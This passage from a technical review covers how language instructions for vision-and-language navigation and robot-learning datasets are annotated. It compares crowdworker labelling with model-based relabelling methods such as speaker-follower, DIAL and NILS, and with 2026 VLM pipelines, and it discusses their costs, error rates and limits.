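The best record of the annotation work comes from Room-to-Room, the navigation dataset that Zhou and Small used. According to *Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2017), which introduced it, more than 400 crowdworkers in the United States spent about 1,600 hours writing 21,567 instructions, or about four and a half minutes per instruction. The workers presumably spent much of that time looking around, since they could fly along the route in a 3D model and turn the camera at any point before they wrote.

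To test the instructions, the researchers gave 1,390 of them to other workers and paid a bonus for stopping within 3 metres of the goal. These workers succeeded 86.4 per cent of the time. Some failures must have been the readers' fault, but some writers had confused left and right. The writers also varied in how much detail they gave. For one route to an office, two of the three writers gave the number on the door, and the third said to take the first room on the left.

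Annotating instructions phrase by phrase can take longer than writing them. For *Grounded Entity-Landmark Adaptive Pre-training for Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2023), annotators marked which landmark in the images each phrase of an instruction referred to. The researchers recruited 100 students, of whom 43 passed a trial of 50 examples. The marking took over 2,000 hours and the revisions another 1,000, together about twice as long as writing the Room-to-Room instructions. *Room-Across-Room* (2020) did not need a separate marking stage. Its annotators spoke their directions while moving along the route, and the software recorded where they were looking as they spoke. This gave 126,000 instructions in English, Hindi and Telugu, with each phrase aligned to a place.

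Robot recordings are usually shorter and annotated less carefully. For *BridgeData V2*, Walke, Black and colleagues (2023) collected 60,096 trajectories of a low-cost arm, mostly by remote control, and had crowdworkers describe the task in each one. The labels cost about $10,000, according to *Scaling Robot Policy Learning via Zero-Shot Labeling with Foundation Models* (2024). That is about 17 cents per trajectory, or one minute of work at $10 an hour.

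One of those 17-cent labels is a link to a YouTube video. Fang, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *MolmoAct2*, found labels such as "lerobot_test" and "Test run" in datasets that hobbyists and laboratories had shared for another cheap robot arm. Error rates in the earlier studies vary widely. Williams and colleagues discarded 174 commands (8 per cent), while Vroman judged a third of instructions badly malformed or inappropriate.

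Still, collecting the recordings costs more than annotating them. *DROID* (2024), a dataset of 76,000 trajectories from 52 buildings, took 12 months to collect and contains 350 hours of robot movement. Replacing annotators with models is therefore useful less for saving money than for getting more, and more varied, sentences from existing recordings.

### The same few sentences

The instructions in existing datasets lack variety. In *Limited Linguistic Diversity in Embodied AI Datasets*, Wanna, Luhtaru and colleagues (2026) examined the wording of datasets commonly used to train and test vision-language-action models. Their audit appears to be the source of the figure Hou and Zhao cite, that fewer than 2 per cent of instructions are unique. The last row shows ALFRED, which is less often used to train such models, for comparison.

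| Dataset | Different sentences | Different words |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | 112 | 79 |
| TacoPlay | 403 | 74 |
| RT-1 | 577 | 49 |
| Bridge (the original version) | 11,693 | 1,189 |
| Language Table | 127,370 | 928 |
| ALFRED | 126,005 | 2,627 |

The 2 per cent figure probably exaggerates the repetition. The audit counts 3.7 million sentences in RT-1, but the dataset's public version has about 87,000 demonstrations, so the audit seems to count each instruction once per time step. Counting each demonstration once would raise RT-1's share of unique instructions from 0.02 per cent to about 0.7 per cent, which is still tiny. The correction could matter much more for Bridge, where people wrote a description of each recording.

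The vocabulary counts don't have this problem. RT-1's 49 words include "pick", "move" and several brands of drink. Of the words in "stay away from the laptop", only "from" is among them. The words also appear in fixed combinations. For example, the robot often picks up a banana but never moves one. Fang and colleagues count 104 instructions for 39,350 episodes in BC-Z, another large dataset.

Wanna and colleagues also looked for negation and conditions, as in "give me the apple that is not rotten". Fewer than 1 per cent of commands contained a negation, and conditions were about as rare. People need such sentences to tell a robot what to avoid, and they were the most useful kind in the mug-table example, but a policy trained on these datasets has had little chance to learn from them. The audit does not test whether more varied wording would improve a policy, and the experiments with machine-written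 labels give better evidence on that.

### Describing routes that nobody described

Models first replaced human annotators on a large scale in navigation. In *Speaker-Follower Models for Vision-and-Language Navigation*, Fried, Hu and colleagues (2018) trained two networks on Room-to-Room. The follower estimates P_F(r | d), the probability of a route r given a description d. The speaker estimates the reverse, P_S(d | r), so it can write a description of any route through the images.

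A program can generate new routes without human help by finding the shortest path between any two points in a scanned building. The researchers sampled 178,000 of these routes in the training buildings and had the speaker describe each one. Crowdworkers would have needed about 13,000 hours to write that many descriptions. The researchers trained the follower on the human and generated instructions together, then on the human ones alone because the generated text was noisy.

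Adding the generated instructions raised the basic follower's success rate in unseen buildings from 19.9 to 24.6 per cent. All four versions of the system tested with and without them gained between 4 and 5 points. The first 45,000 instructions, a quarter of the total, raised the basic follower's rate to 22.8 per cent, which is more than half of the full gain. The improvement is real but modest for a training set that grew more than tenfold. LangGoalIRL's generator, which came two years later, still left rooms out of its descriptions.

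The speaker turned out to be more useful for interpreting instructions than for writing them. At test time, the follower proposes up to 40 routes, and the system picks the one that maximises:

P_S(d | r)^0.95 × P_F(r | d)^0.05

The first factor is how likely someone would be to describe the route this way. In one example, the instruction was to stop in front of the bed. The follower alone went through the wrong door and stopped at a table that looked like a bed, while the speaker gave a higher score to a route that ended at an actual bed. Choosing among the proposals by the follower's score gave a success rate of 30.5 per cent, and adding the speaker raised it to 39.3 per cent.

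This use is less practical outside a simulator, where a robot has to go and look at each route before it can score it. For a competition, Fried and colleagues changed the search so that the agent travelled between candidate routes. Its average path was then 1,257 metres, compared with 12 metres when it could search without travelling.

### Spreading a few thousand captions over a large dataset

Robot laboratories often have a short command for each recording but no fuller description. Xiao, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Robotic Skill Acquisition via Instruction Augmentation with Vision-Language Models*, had 80,000 demonstrations in an office kitchen, which operators had recorded by following 551 fixed commands. Crowdworkers described 2,800 of them, twice each. The researchers' method, DIAL, then extended those 5,600 captions to the rest:

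1. Fine-tune CLIP to match the first and last images of a demonstration with its human caption.
2. Make a list of 18,719 possible instructions, from the captions and from suggestions by GPT-3.
3. For each of the 80,000 demonstrations, compute how well every instruction on the list matches, and convert the scores into probabilities that add up to one.
4. Keep every instruction with a probability of at least p, and train a policy on the demonstrations with their new labels as well as the old ones.

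With a threshold of p = 0.2, a demonstration can get at most five new labels, and many get none. The threshold filters out the model's lower-ranked guesses, which are often wrong. When people checked the labels for 50 demonstrations, only a fifth of the twentieth-best guesses were correct.

The researchers tested policies on 60 instructions that were not in the training data, such as "knock down the right soda". Without the new labels, the policy succeeded 42.5 per cent of the time. The table shows the results for different rules for keeping labels.

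| Rule | New labels | Correct | Policy success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability at least 0.3 | 17,013 | 76.0% | 56.3% |
| Probability at least 0.2 | 38,516 | 68.8% | 60.0% |
| Probability at least 0.1 | 128,422 | 61.9% | 40.0% |
| Best guess for each demonstration | 80,000 | 68.0% | 50.0% |
| Best ten guesses | 800,000 | 57.0% | 35.0% |

At the best setting, nearly a third of the new labels (about 12,000) were wrong, but the policy still improved by 17.5 percentage points. This improvement is a little over two standard errors, given 80 trials per policy. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 quadrupled the number of wrong labels and eliminated the improvement. A policy can apparently tolerate many false descriptions, but adding more labels doesn't make up for lower accuracy.

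New wording helped only when the labeller had access to images of the scene. Replacing words with synonyms lowered success to 27.5 per cent, and using GPT-3's rewritten instructions without checking them against the images lowered it to 30.0 per cent. A model given only the text "pick up the can" cannot infer whether the can was the one on the left. For the same reason, *Task Robustness via Re-Labelling Vision-Action Robot Data* (2026) gives a VLM the first image of a recording when asking it for paraphrases.

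The human captions also helped the policy more than the labels DIAL derived from them. When Xiao and colleagues trained the policy without the captioned demonstrations but with the operators' commands and DIAL's labels, its success rate fell from 60.0 to 36.7 per cent. It fell to 47.5 per cent when they left out the commands instead.

### Labelling without robot captions

DIAL needs recordings that already contain one task each. NILS, the system in *Scaling Robot Policy Learning via Zero-Shot Labeling with Foundation Models*, takes long recordings of a robot doing one thing after another and needs no robot captions for training. It combines several pretrained models:

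1. A VLM lists the objects in eight frames, and other models merge the different names for each object and track it through the video.
2. The system records when an object moves, when its state changes, how it lies relative to other objects, and how close the gripper is.
3. Where several of these signals agree that something has changed, the system ends one task and begins the next.
4. A program turns the changes into simple sentences, such as one saying that the drawer went from open to closed, and a language model rewrites them as an instruction.

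People judged the labels for 14 long recordings with about 290 tasks. They found 84 per cent of NILS's labels correct when it was given the true start and end of each task, and 66 per cent when it had to find these boundaries itself. The performance of (SL)³ also fell more when boundaries were missing than when text was missing, so deciding where a task ends seems to be harder than labelling it. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024, labelled 51 per cent of the tasks correctly even with the true boundaries. It and competing models usually named the right object but misjudged what had happened to it over time.

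Labelling 31,000 Bridge trajectories with NILS cost about $200, compared with $5,000 for crowdworkers. The researchers trained the same policy on each set of labels and tested both versions on a real robot, with 30 trials each. The policy succeeded in 63 per cent of trials when trained on NILS labels and 60 per cent when trained on crowdworkers' labels, a difference of one success.

The simulated tests are less favourable. Neither policy succeeded more than 5 per cent of the time, so a more informative measure is how often the robot grasped the object named in the instruction. It did so in 29.6 per cent of trials when trained with NILS labels. The paper reports 41.7 per cent with human labels, although its figures for the three separate tasks average 35.3 per cent. With either figure, the policy learned more from the crowdworkers' labels about which object a sentence meant, despite the labels'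 faults.

Uncertain labels also hurt performance, as they did with DIAL. In a toy kitchen, the researchers trained one policy only on the language model's high-confidence labels. They trained another on the uncertain cases too, repeating each of those demonstrations with every label the model suggested, and it performed worse.

### Labelling in 2026

Two years later, a single VLM can do much of what NILS needed several models to do. *From Foundation to Application* (2026) used Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, to divide every video in a pretraining set into subtasks and write an instruction for each. The researchers told the model to start a new subtask only if the object or the type of action changed, or if the robot paused for some time. This keeps the level of detail consistent, which crowdworkers rarely manage.

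Other researchers use VLMs to describe each recording more fully. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Instruct Your Robot*, relabelled more than a million clips with four kinds of description: the motion, the scene, the arm's posture and the purpose of the segment. Each description takes one call to the model and costs less than a cent. The network and the demonstrations stayed the same, so any change in performance came from the language.

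No single kind of description was best for every task. When closing a toaster oven, the policy succeeded 60 per cent of the time with ordinary labels, 74 per cent with descriptions of motion and 40 per cent with descriptions of purpose. The researchers therefore trained a small model to supply a suitable description based on the scene as the robot worked. This raised average success on 17 kitchen tasks by 5 percentage points. Picking the best kind for each task after seeing the results would have added another 3 points, though chance inflates that figure.

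The most detailed pipeline is Tateno, Ohkawa and colleagues (2026), in *YUBI-STAG*, from October. It deals with two-handed work, in which a label such as "pick a part and place it in a box" omits which gripper did what. Since the recording devices have no sense of touch, a vision model first finds when each gripper is in contact with something and outlines the object. A VLM then works through four questions in order, each with the earlier answers to hand:

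- Which objects are in the scene, and what are they like?
- What did each gripper do at each stage, and did one hand support the other or pass it something?
- What changed about the object between first contact and release?
- How would all of this read as one description?

The answers refer to each object by a fixed identifier, so two identical screws don't get mixed up when a gripper lets go of one and picks it up again. The researchers also trained a VLM to produce the same annotations from unedited video in far fewer calls, and it kept much of the original accuracy on ten kinds of task it had not trained on. They used the annotations to fine-tune a policy based on π0.5, which had already trained on 8,434 hours of recordings. The policy then followed instructions about which gripper to use and where to put things, details that the original labels did not include.

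### What the labelling models still take from people

All of these systems relied at some point on language written by people. Fried and colleagues' speaker learned only from human instructions, and DIAL learned from 5,600 human-written captions. NILS used no human captions of robot data, but it relied on CLIP-like models and VLMs, which learn to match words to images from text that people wrote for other reasons.

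The 2026 pipelines generally start from labels too. Kim and colleagues gave their VLM the existing task description, a list of objects and the labels of the neighbouring segments. YUBI-STAG starts with short action labels with start and end times. Tateno and colleagues also filtered the first training examples for their contact detector by hand and refined the detector on a small set of precise human annotations. So people now write much less text per recording, but what remains often marks the task boundaries, which NILS found hardest to supply.

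Human annotation is also still the standard for checking model output. Tateno and colleagues annotated 100 episodes by hand to evaluate their system, marking 2,201 periods of contact. For *VLA-Δ* (2026), Qwen3.8 divided and labelled the demonstrations, and people then audited a sample from each part of the data. Auditing a sample takes much less work than labelling everything, but it seems hard to eliminate, because a model that misreads a scene when labelling it is likely to misread it in the same way when checking the label.

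Labels still need to be checked, because the number of distinct labels doesn't show whether they are correct. Fang and colleagues used Qwen3.5-27B to rewrite the instructions in their robot datasets, which raised the number of distinct instructions from 71,121 to 146,485. However, they had asked the model for instructions of random lengths, which would raise the count by itself, and the count would include any wrong instructions.

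Models and crowdworkers make different errors. A careless worker pastes in a link, which a simple filter can remove, while a VLM writes a fluent sentence about something that did not happen. One reward model, for example, described fingers closing round a drawer handle when they had slid off it. When people checked the counterfactual labels from Glossop and colleagues (2025), about 30 per cent were wrong. This was about the same share as for DIAL three years earlier, although the later task was harder. General-purpose models have improved a great deal since, and labels for simple tasks probably have too.

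### What only the demonstrator can say

Even a perfect labeller would leave one gap. Write θ for what the demonstrator wanted, τ for the recording and ℓ for a label. If the labeller sees only the recording, then once τ is known, ℓ cannot depend any further on θ, and Bayes' rule gives:

p(θ | τ, ℓ) = p(θ | τ)

The label contains no information about this particular demonstrator beyond what is in the recording, but it can add the labeller's knowledge of people in general. In the mug example, suppose nine out of ten people who take the demonstrated path are worried about the laptop. A good VLM will then always write "keep the mug away from the laptop", and will be wrong about one demonstrator in ten, with no way to tell which one.

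This limit applies equally to a crowdworker watching the video. DIAL's annotators saw only the first and last images, so they could not describe how the robot had moved. The whole video would have shown them the movement, but not why the operator chose it. For learning preferences, the important difference is therefore between demonstrators and onlookers. Most human annotation in this field has come from onlookers, and models can take over much of that work because a recording contains most of what an onlooker needs.

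Demonstrators could easily provide more annotation than they do. Walke and colleagues let their operators do any task the scene allowed and, to save time, did not ask them to name it. Crowdworkers later had to work out from the video what the operators already knew they were trying to do. An operator who follows a fixed list of commands has less to add, since someone else chose the goal.

Demonstrators would not need to write much to state their preferences, because one preference usually holds for many demonstrations. In the real-robot test of Masked IRL, 50 sentences could have covered all 1,200 recordings. Masked IRL's clarifications showed that even incomplete sentences would help, though demonstrators would still leave out whatever they took for granted.
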